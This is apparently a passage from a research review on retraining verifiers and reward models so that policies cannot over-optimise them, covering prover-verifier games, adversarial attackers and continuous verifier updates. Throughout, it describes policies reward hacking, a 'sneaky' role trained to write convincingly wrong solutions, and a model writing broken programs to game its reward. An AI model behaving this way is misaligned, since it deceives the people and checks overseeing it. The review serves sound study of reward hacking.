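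Balancing correct and incorrect solutions keeps the new data informative, because with a pairwise loss the verifier learns only from pairs that contain one of each. If a share p of the solutions to a problem is correct, a random pair meets this condition with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, but only 9.5% when p is 0.05, as it might be after a collapse.

Balancing also makes it harder for the verifier to judge a solution by which policy wrote it. Suppose a collapsed policy puts the same odd phrase in every solution, and 90% of its solutions are wrong. A verifier trained on an unbalanced sample could learn to treat the phrase as a sign of error, and would then penalise correct solutions containing it. If the sample is balanced so that half of the solutions with the phrase are correct, the phrase doesn't predict correctness, and the verifier has to use other features to separate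 correct solutions from wrong ones.

Balancing also has a theoretical justification. If a verifier gave every solution the same low score, maximising that score would not push the policy towards correct solutions. If the policy then happened to write only wrong ones, the low scores would all be justified, and training would not push either model to change. Labelled correct solutions prevent this because the verifier has to rank them above the incorrect ones.

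The opposite failure, in which a verifier overrates an exploit that no policy has written yet, is harder to prevent because nothing in the verifier's data will correct it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game with roles, a stable outcome requires a verifier that rejects every wrong solution. The proof doesn't cover iterative Goodharting, because it applies only when the policy's reward depends on correctness as well as the score.

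Sampling the verifier's training solutions from all of the policy's checkpoints, not only the last, helps in two ways. If the policy has collapsed completely on a problem, it produces no correct solutions to balance the wrong ones, but its earlier checkpoints probably do. The next policy also starts again from the original weights and is likely to pass through similar stages, so the verifier needs to score solutions from every stage accurately. However, if most of the correct solutions come from early checkpoints and most of the wrong ones from late checkpoints, the verifier can again learn to recognise a style instead of a mistake.

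Using separate halves of the problems stops the verifier from memorising answers to the problems the policy trains on. If it had trained on labelled solutions to the kennel problem, it could have memorised that 147 is right and 56 is wrong. A policy training on that problem would then seem unable to exploit the verifier, even if the same exploit worked on every new problem. The split also filters out most tricks that work on only one problem in the policy's half, because they will rarely appear in solutions to the verifier's half. General habits, such as using a misleading phrase, will still appear there. The experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that these habits do the most damage, so the filter is probably useful.

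The number of solutions stays constant and both models start afresh, which isolates the effect of the new data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on more comparisons hold up better under optimisation, so a growing dataset could have improved later verifiers even if the new solutions were no more informative than the old ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) adopted the fresh start for a different game between provers and verifiers.

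Replacing old solutions with new ones may make the verifier more likely to forget an earlier exploit. Restarting the policy discards what it learned in the previous round. It also means that the experiment doesn't test Gao and colleagues' prediction about retraining, which concerned a policy that continues from where it stopped.

### Results by verifier size

In general, the policy took more steps to collapse in later rounds, but how much retraining helped depended on the size of the verifier.

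| Verifier's pretraining computation, relative to the policy's | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Smaller gain |
| 1/1,000 | Smaller gain, with some loss of robustness in later rounds |
| 3/1,000 to 1/100 | Largest gain |
| Equal | Smaller gain |

Among verifiers that used up to 1/100 of the policy's computation, larger ones needed fewer rounds before a policy could train for the full 8,000 steps without collapsing. Policies trained against larger verifiers also reached a higher peak accuracy, which means those verifiers' scores were a better guide to solving the problems. Peak accuracy matters because a verifier could also resist exploitation by giving the policy little to learn from.

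Kirchner and colleagues don't explain why medium-sized verifiers gained the most. For the version with roles, they suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a policy can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Either explanation could apply here, and the largest verifier may also have had less room to improve.

Tuning may account for some of the differences. Kirchner and colleagues mainly tuned the share of solutions taken from each earlier round, and they tuned it only for the verifier with 1/1,000 of the policy's computation. Verifiers of other sizes might have done better with their own mixtures. But the verifier they tuned it for was the one that sometimes got worse, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for that decline. It could reflect forgotten exploits or ordinary variation between training runs.

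### Other attackers, best-of-n and human judges

A verifier that resists one kind of training may still be easy to fool in another way. Kirchner and colleagues took retrained verifiers of two sizes, 1/1,000 and 3/1,000, and used two reward formulas to train new policies to attack them with wrong solutions that score highly. They counted an attack as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and they scored as highly as the ordinary policy's. Verifiers from later rounds sometimes took longer to defeat.

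The difference in incentives makes this result unsurprising. Suppose that correct solutions to a problem score 2.0 and a certain exploit scores 1.9. A score-maximising policy will favour the correct solutions, so training will not collapse and the exploit will seldom enter the verifier's data. An attacker rewarded only for wrong solutions will favour the exploit. A verifier can therefore resist a score-maximising policy even if it gives wrong solutions high scores, as long as correct solutions score higher than the wrong ones the policy can reach.

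The improvement was clearer in the best-of-n test. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the policy at the end of a round, then checked whether that round's verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. Random choice would succeed half the time at any n, so a policy could not raise the result just by solving more problems. With the 3/1,000 verifier, the success rate rose in later rounds.

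However, the solutions changed between rounds along with the verifier. A round's wrong solutions come from a policy that has just learned to fool that round's verifier only if the round ended in collapse. Part of the improvement may therefore be another sign that later policies had more trouble finding exploits. Testing every round's verifier on one fixed set of solutions would separate changes in the verifier from changes in the solutions.

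Balancing also restricts the test to problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions. In the main study with roles, about a third of the problems in each round had only correct or only incorrect solutions among 128 samples. The easiest and hardest problems are therefore the most likely to be excluded.

Retraining did not measurably help people judge the policy's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave ten people one minute to judge each solution, using solutions from the end of each of three rounds, and found no significant difference in accuracy between rounds. They describe this pilot study as potentially flawed. The judges saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change or created a false one.

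The pilot's solutions also came from training against the 1/1,000 verifier, which had gained little from retraining. A later study of the method with roles was better designed, with 75 judges, randomly assigned solutions and almost 16,000 judgements, but it did not include iterative Goodharting. The pilot is thus weak evidence that retraining does not affect readability, and nobody has shown that retraining improves it.

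### What "robust" meant

Kirchner and colleagues called a verifier perfectly robust to Goodharting if the policy's training accuracy did not fall below 20% within 8,000 steps. That is a long run by the standards of their experiments. After 7,000 steps, people already found it hard to follow the output of a policy rewarded only for correct answers. Lasting 8,000 steps is therefore a real achievement for a small verifier, but the criterion misses several kinds of failure.

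A policy whose accuracy fell from 70% to 30% and stayed there would still have met the criterion. The criterion can also be met when a collapse has only been postponed. If retraining halved the exploits' score advantage in the earlier worked example, accuracy at k = 100 would be 78% instead of 6%. A developer who stopped there would see no collapse, but the exploits would still cause one with enough further optimisation.

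The search for exploits was also narrow. Every round used the same starting policy, training algorithm and KL penalty, so the verifiers may have learned to resist only the exploits that this search tends to find. All the problems were grade-school mathematics, where solutions follow fairly standard patterns. A stronger policy, a weaker penalty or harder problems could lead to exploits that never came up in these rounds.

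A policy that only maximises a reward model's score can miss many errors that a dedicated attacker would find. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a preference reward model with two attackers. One was a policy trained only to maximise the model's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The other, the dedicated attacker, was trained to find responses that this model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. An attack counted as successful if the response scored above average on the first model but far below average on a stronger model that stood in for human judgement. The score-maximising policy succeeded on 2.9% of the training prompts, and the dedicated attacker on 92.9%.

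The comparison favoured the dedicated attacker because it made four attempts per prompt and submitted the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. Without this filtering, it still succeeded 73% of the time. The reward model therefore had many weaknesses that ordinary training on its score had hardly exposed. The same could be true of a verifier that withstands 8,000 steps, although the two studies differ in task and method.

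### Later evidence

No one appears to have published a replication of iterative Goodharting in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which repeated part of the 2024 work with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. It reproduced only the version with roles, and changed the verifier's loss and the training algorithm. The results for score-maximising policies still rest on one set of experiments with models that outsiders can't inspect.

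Studies of preference reward models have also found early gains that level off. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to plateau after three rounds. Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward model from scratch on the attacks they had found. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little benefit to the policies trained on the model.

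*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test for verifiers of correctness. They trained two small policies on the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They either kept the verifier fixed or updated it at every training step. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
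| Fixed verifier | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Verifier updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the verifier held fixed, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark dropped sharply at around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated verifier, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving, although the result was only about half a percentage point better than the rule-based checker's.

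The experiment differs from iterative Goodharting in three important ways. The verifier sees the correct answer, which makes its task easier. Both models train continuously instead of starting afresh. An assistant model creates the wrong solutions in the verifier's training data by taking rollouts that a rule-based checker has marked correct and rewriting them to end in a wrong answer, so these solutions are not the policy's own exploits. The verifier therefore became harder to exploit without training on labelled examples of the exploits. One possible reason is that the updates kept changing the verifier's errors before the policy could learn to exploit them consistently. Another is that the updates trained the verifier to pay more attention to the final answer.

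The verifier's accuracy on a fixed benchmark barely changed, from 89.4% before the policy's training began to around 89.7% throughout the updates. Without these updates, the same verifier had led both policies to collapse, so the updates must have changed how it scored solutions outside the benchmark.

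## Does it help to train a policy to be convincingly wrong?

It probably helps, at least when every training problem has an answer key. A policy trained to write wrong solutions that score highly exposes verifier errors that a score-maximising policy can miss, and verifiers retrained on these solutions have become harder to fool. But the main experiment changed other things too, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the wrong solutions.

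### A game between a prover and a verifier

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up a game between two neural networks. The prover sends the verifier a message about a yes-or-no question, which the verifier has to answer. Training rewards the verifier for the right answer, but rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes. The prover can therefore gain by sending good evidence when the right answer is yes, but only by misleading the verifier when it is no.

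In one experiment, each image contained a plus sign and the question was whether the plus had a certain colour. The verifier could process only part of the image, so the prover sent it a position to look at. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus when the answer was yes. When the answer was no, it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

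A verifier can reach high accuracy during training without checking the evidence, by learning what Anil and colleagues call the prover's "tell", a quirk in the messages that reveals the right answer. To test for this, they froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier scored 1.00 and 0.99 at rejecting false claims. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer scored 0 in both tests.

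They also studied the game's equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy, and found that the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover goes first, and half of the right answers are yes. The prover's penalty is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages are informative, the verifier might learn to put that probability at 99% when the answer is yes and 1% when it is no, which gives an average penalty of 2.3. If the messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than 50% every time, and the penalty is only 0.69, so the prover does best by sending noise.

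If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover and the prover has no reason to be informative. Every equilibrium is good only if the verifier commits first, before it knows which problems it will face. The verifier is then sound, meaning no prover can convince it to answer yes when the correct answer is no, and complete, meaning some prover can convince it to answer yes whenever yes is correct.

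### One policy with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models that write whole solutions. They trained a single policy to play two roles, depending on its prompt. The reward favours high-scoring solutions that are correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. In the next round, the verifier trains on labelled solutions from both roles.

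They proved a theorem about an idealised version of this game. Let v be a solution's score, between 0 and 1, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's reward r(v, q) must meet two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores, so a solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that suit the role, a higher score earns more.

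The theorem also assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that the policy can learn to give any solution to any problem. The verifier's loss is zero only if it gives a score of 1 to every correct solution that the policy writes and 0 to every incorrect one.

Under these assumptions, the game in which the verifier moves first is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is sound and the pair is complete, meaning that the helpful role solves every problem correctly and always scores 1.

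1. A perfect verifier would have zero loss whatever the policy wrote. A verifier that moves first can therefore always get zero loss, and at an equilibrium it does.
2. The helpful role must be correct on every problem, because otherwise it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. Since the verifier's loss is zero, these solutions all score 1.
3. By the same reasoning, the sneaky role is wrong on every problem, and its solutions all score 0.
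4. If any other incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky role could earn more by switching to it. At an equilibrium no such switch is possible, so every incorrect solution scores 0.

The game needs a sneaky role because soundness concerns the worst case, while ordinary training minimises a verifier's average loss. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that a verifier with a low average loss can still accept incorrect code from a prover that sets out to fool it. The sneaky role supplies bad cases for the verifier to train on.

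The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Real policies can't learn every possible solution, and the verifier trains on solutions from past policies, not on those the next policy will produce.

### Why the theorem does not cover a score-maximising policy

A score-maximising policy's reward is r(v, q) = v. This breaks the first condition because a wrong solution earns as much as a correct one with the same score. Two kinds of bad equilibrium then become possible.

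In one equilibrium, the verifier gives every solution a score of 0 and the policy always writes wrong solutions. The verifier's loss is zero because every solution it sees is wrong. The policy gets 0 whatever it writes, so solving problems correctly would not raise its score.

In the other case, the policy is correct but the verifier is unsound. The verifier may overrate a wrong solution, but the policy never writes it because correct ones score higher, so the verifier's loss is still zero. A policy trained in a sneaky role would write it, and the verifier would then learn to reject it.

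Balanced data prevent the first failure in practice, because the verifier must rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. They don't prevent the second, because the only wrong solutions in the data are ones that some policy has written.

A similar problem can arise when one model is both policy and verifier. *V1* (2026) trains a language model to write programs and to compare pairs of them, with test results as the labels. If both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may learn to write empty or obviously broken ones, because judging them correctly is easy and earns the full verification reward. The method therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct program. It also gives no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the true label of 0 or 1, because otherwise the model learns to score everything near 0.5.

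### Keeping the two roles alike

Kirchner and colleagues tried two rewards for the roles. The *gated* reward (Correctness-Gated Convincingness) is the solution's score if the solution suits the role, and −2 if it doesn't. The *relative* reward (Signed Relative Convincingness) compares the solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference if the solution suits the role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. If the score is at or below the average, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution suits the role.

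Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem in the sneaky role, and their average score is 0.5.

| Solution | Score | Relative reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a subtle flaw | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Nonsense | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The average reward is −0.25 in both columns. The gated reward puts the obviously flawed solution above that average, so training makes it more common. The relative reward puts it well below the average, and even below the correct solution, so the policy can gain only from wrong solutions that score as well as good ones.

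The gated reward fits the theorem's conditions better than the relative reward, but it worked worse. Under the relative reward, the sneaky role took longer to succeed with each round, whereas under the gated reward it succeeded sooner in round 3 than in round 1 and began to take longer only from round 5. Under the gated reward, its accuracy also fell quickly while its scores rose slowly, as expected from the table.

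Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward lets the two roles develop different styles. A verifier can then lower its loss by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics, because most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong. The style would be the kind of tell that Anil and colleagues had warned about.

To measure how alike the roles were, they trained very small models to detect which role had written a solution, one for every 400 steps of the policy's training. Under the relative reward, the detectors could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round (AUC close to 1), but did no better than guessing throughout the last round (AUC near 0.5). Under the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

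This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The roles might also look alike in the last round because the sneaky role was failing and still wrote many correct solutions. The researchers also tuned the mixture of old and new data for the relative reward and reused that mixture for the gated one, which may have disadvantaged the gated reward.

### Attacks by separate policies

The sneaky role's growing difficulty could have come from sharing weights with the helpful role rather than from a better verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore attacked the verifiers with new policies that had no helpful role. They trained one policy on the relative reward, one on the gated reward and one on the score alone, and used the same success criteria as in the score-only experiments.

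All three attackers needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round of the game, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the policy's pretraining computation. With 1/1,000, the relative and score-only attackers kept finding exploits until round 4. These attacks cover only a small part of what an adversary could try, and the researchers did not use standard methods for finding adversarial text.

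Training was similar for verifiers that used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the policy's computation. With a verifier that used 1/10,000, training became unstable and the helpful role's writing degenerated. For example, one solution to a question about a father's age concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the policy, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Poor tuning could explain some of these failures.

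The sneaky role's mistakes also became subtler. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky role calculated 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answered 75 instead of 45.

### Human judges and the loss of accuracy

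Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small verifier can check are also easier for people to check. They randomly assigned solutions to 75 judges, who had 45 seconds for each and could not use calculators or scratch paper. The judges made 15,983 judgements, and the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful role's solutions from later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting policy's, although the policy now solved many more problems. By contrast, OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a policy trained only for correct answers.

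In later rounds, people also got worse at spotting flaws in sneaky solutions, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from the smaller pilot study, which had the design problems described earlier.

The readable solutions were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues think the true loss may be smaller, because their policy had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. If a second model wrote the explanation, readability might reduce accuracy less, or not at all.

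### Comparison with training on the score alone

Verifiers trained with roles withstood all three attackers for longer, including the score-only one. Verifiers trained with iterative Goodharting, the score-only scheme, only sometimes improved against sneaky attackers. This suggests that training with roles protects against a wider range of attackers, as the theory predicts.

The size of the advantage is unknown. A round with roles usually ended when sneaky solutions became as convincing as helpful ones, whereas a score-only round ended when accuracy collapsed, so the verifiers learned from different kinds of failure. Neither scheme was tuned much. The researchers also didn't report a version with only the helpful role, which would have shown what the sneaky role adds. The human results can't establish the size of the advantage either, because score-only solutions were included only in the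 pilot.

The schemes also need different labels. Training with roles requires an answer key for the policy's problems, because the reward depends on correctness. Score-only training needs one only for the verifier's problems, apart from any labels used to decide when to stop.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the policy's work between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it argued for a wrong answer, and it was given the correct one so that it could avoid it.

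When the solver is wrong, the translator in its faithful role must present a wrong answer. The reward then penalises above-average scores, so the translator doesn't learn to make the solver's mistakes convincing. Kim and Lee's equilibrium theorem resembles the earlier one, but requires the translator to be faithful instead of always correct.

After eight rounds, the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems.

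| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game with two roles | 22.3% |

A translator that copies the answer keeps the accuracy almost by definition, so what matters is whether its solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They show one example in which the translator's solution became much shorter over the rounds. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The final version calculates 126 for the second day and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition that the first version included.

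The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly in this comparison. It achieved about a quarter of the solver's gain in accuracy, whereas OpenAI reports about half for the original experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that their policy may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

### Adversaries that change a single step

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to verifiers that judge individual steps. An adversary is trained to turn a correct step from a reference solution into a wrong one. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program labels the new step by comparing it with the original. The two models each have 8 billion parameters and are trained alternately.

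The program also requires the new step to resemble the original in length and wording, which limits how far the adversary can develop its own style. But half of the verifier's data are reference steps, all correct, and the other half are the adversary's wrong steps, so any remaining difference in style would still reveal the label.

Juneja and colleagues used the verifier to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They reported an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier step verifier, but the individual scores in their table give an average gain of about 2.3 points. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter policy with the verifier as its reward. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward was for correct final answers. This result shows that the score can be a useful reward, but it doesn't show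 how long a policy could train on it before over-optimisation began.

The verifier still missed some kinds of error, such as applying a theorem when its conditions aren't met. For example, it accepted solutions that used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their adversary was too small to produce such mistakes. In a separate comparison, enlarging the adversary improved results more than enlarging the verifier did, which fits that explanation.

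## What data, starting point and timing work best for retraining?

Retraining works best when the verifier trains on the current policy's rollouts as well as older ones. A policy that has already over-optimised rarely recovers under a better verifier, so it is safer to restart it from an earlier version. The best timing is less clear, because retraining in rounds and updating the verifier at almost every step have both reduced over-optimisation.

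### Why labels from the start of training are not enough

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a learned reward needs fresh data. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's output. These steps ran at the same time, so new comparisons always covered recent behaviour.

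In one experiment, all the comparisons were gathered at the start of training instead of throughout it. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policies performed poorly. Human error can't explain this, because a simulated judge made the comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same shots. A beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones.

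In their main method, Christiano and colleagues collected labels more and more slowly, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps so far. Each doubling of the training length therefore got the same number of labels, so steps 2 million to 4 million got as many as steps 1 million to 2 million. They wanted to have a good reward model early on and keep correcting it as the policy reached new situations. They also tried to pick the most useful comparisons by asking about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

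### What to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf and colleagues studied retraining over several rounds with preference reward models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and answered general instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the reward models they were testing had 70 or 160 million. Each round went as follows:

1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
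2. The large model picked the better answer in each pair.
3. A new small reward model trained on those choices.
4. The policy trained against the small model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for every set-up except one, which had four.

Wolf and colleagues compared three training sets for the new reward model: the newest 1,000 comparisons, a mixture of the same size drawn equally from all rounds, and all the comparisons collected so far. Using all the comparisons worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. In the first round, the policy's true score became negative once the divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence with all three training sets.

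The mixture did only slightly better than the newest data alone. This suggests that keeping all the data helped mainly by giving the reward model more comparisons, 4,000 instead of 1,000 by the fourth round. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues did not run a test with 4,000 comparisons from the newest policy, which would show whether old data have any special value.

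The experiments also tested reusing old reward models instead of old data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the models so far was no better than using the newest one. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from any model worked almost as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score makes exploits harder to find because a bad answer has to score highly with every model at once. But both methods require running every old reward model throughout the policy's training.

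Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up. Wolf and colleagues relate this to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labelling the new answers and retraining would produce the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model only under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause small changes in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. In the earlier worked example, lowering the exploits' score from 0.99 to 0.89 would cut their share at k = 100 from 93% to less than 0.1%. Each round can therefore produce very different behaviour from the one before, and retraining may never reach a stable model.

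### Where to restart the policy

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the original policy, the policy from the end of the previous round, and a blend of the weights from the start and end of the previous round.

Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The blend improved steadily on average and did better with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover.

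A better reward model can't easily repair such a policy because reinforcement learning needs good answers to reinforce. Long training makes a policy's output less varied. If it writes a good answer only once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 256 answers has about a 2.5% chance of containing one. The original policy still writes many kinds of answer, so a better reward model has a range of answers to select from.

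Restarting forces the policy to relearn everything useful from the previous round and limits how much it can gain from further rounds. If developers stop a round before the policy over-optimises, continuing from that point may be as safe as restarting, but Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and did not test this.

### What changes when labels are correct answers

Correctness labels are easier to reuse than preferences. A preference records which of two answers was better, whereas a correctness label applies to a single solution and stays true in every later round. Developers can therefore pair a correct solution from the first round with an exploit from the fourth. Ten correct and ten incorrect solutions to the same problem give 100 training pairs. If a program does the labelling, keeping all the old data requires only extra computation.

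With correctness labels, developers can also see accuracy falling as a policy collapses, and stop the round before the policy is too damaged to train further. Preference data may look normal even after a collapse, because one of two terrible answers can still be better than the other.

Correctness labels can be unbalanced because a batch of solutions may be almost all wrong or almost all right, whereas a comparison usually has a winner and a loser. Kirchner and colleagues therefore balanced each round's new solutions before mixing them with older ones.

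Keeping old data and restarting damaged policies should also work for verifiers of correctness, because neither practice depends on the kind of label. It is harder to say whether three rounds are also enough for these verifiers.

### Updating the verifier with every batch

When developers train in rounds, the verifier stays fixed while the policy changes. PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, avoids this by updating a process reward model continuously, using only labels for final answers. Its scores for individual steps build on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The verifier is itself a language model, π_φ. A solution's score compares its probability under the verifier with its probability under a fixed reference model:

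score(y) = log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)].

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). The log ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms within a step gives a score for that step.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the verifier gives them 2, 0.5 and 0.2 times the probability that the reference model does. The steps score 0.69, −0.69 and −1.61, for a total of −1.61. The logistic function converts this total to a 17% chance that the solution is correct. The last step scores lowest, which marks it as the most likely mistake.

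*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how PRIME uses these scores in training:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier scores every token.
3. A checker marks each solution correct or incorrect.
4. The method discards problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect.
5. The verifier trains on the remaining solutions, so that its total scores predict the checker's marks better.
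6. The policy trains on the same batch, using the token scores as rewards, and the cycle repeats.

The checker's labels keep the verifier up to date without separate data collection. Discarding one-sided problems also limits the imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions. But each update uses only the current batch, so the verifier could forget older exploits, as the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest.

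*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also tested which data are most useful for this kind of verifier, but with a fixed policy. Adding solutions helped more than adding problems, and the problems had to be relevant to the target task. Making the solutions more varied did not help, nor did adding labels for individual steps.

The step scores may still be a poor guide to where a solution goes wrong. Each label covers a whole solution, so a later mistake can lower the score of a sound step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well verifiers find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. A verifier of the same type as PRIME's scored 26.7 out of 100 after training on 3,200 labelled solutions, and 41.5 after training on 197,000. A generative verifier, which wrote out its checks before giving a verdict,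 scored 77.7 after training on only 3,200.

The generative verifier had a head start because its base model scored 63.8 before training, but training on labels for final answers still clearly improved its ability to check steps. Fan and colleagues show that this improvement should weaken when the verifier can guess the outcome without checking the steps. That could happen during retraining if most wrong solutions share a recognisable style.

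### Why Cooper does not train on the policy's own mistakes

Cooper, the method of Hong and colleagues described earlier, also updates its verifier at every step. Its wrong examples are made by an assistant model that rewrites correct solutions, because many of the rollouts rejected by its rule-based checker would be falsely labelled as wrong. On a mathematics benchmark, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. As a result, 28% of the answers it rejected were correct.

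If the checker doesn't mark a rewritten solution as wrong, the assistant tries again. If no attempt succeeds, the verifier skips that problem.

The reported average is 38.9%, but the Qwen policy's scores on the five benchmarks average only 29.2%, so the fixed verifier in the experiment probably did more damage than the reported figure suggests.

Hong and colleagues first trained the verifier on single solutions but updated it with the pairwise loss during the policy's training, so its scores may not stay calibrated.

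### RL Tango and the early shortage of correct solutions

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, alternates between training the policy and the verifier, with three policy updates for every verifier update. The policy writes a solution in steps. The verifier then writes a critique, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict.

The policy's reward combines a check against the answer key with the verifier's marks for each step. Each mark is worth plus or minus 1/K, where K is the number of steps, so the policy can't increase its reward just by adding steps. With the main training algorithm, the weight on the marks falls from 10% to 0.1% over time to limit reward hacking. The verifier gets a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key, plus a bonus for following the required format. Its training uses no labels for individual steps.

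Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. The researchers solved this by weighting the verifier's training examples. Each solution's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. If 5 out of 100 solutions are correct, each correct one counts about 4.4 times as much as an incorrect one, which raises the correct solutions' share of the total weight from 5% to 19%. The researchers also trained the verifier for 40 steps before the policy began to use its scores.

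The imbalance can reverse later, once the policy gets most problems right. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore use equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in every batch. They also leave out problems that the model never solves and draw solutions from many problems, so that a few don't dominate.

*RL Tango* used a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, to test whether the verifier and the policy both need to keep learning. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps. It improved as the reward gave more weight to the answer key, but ended up worse than a policy trained without a verifier. With the policy frozen instead, the verifier soon stopped improving. Training both gave the best results. But the frozen verifier's marks were inaccurate from the start, so the experiment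 doesn't separate the harm of an outdated verifier from that of a weak one.

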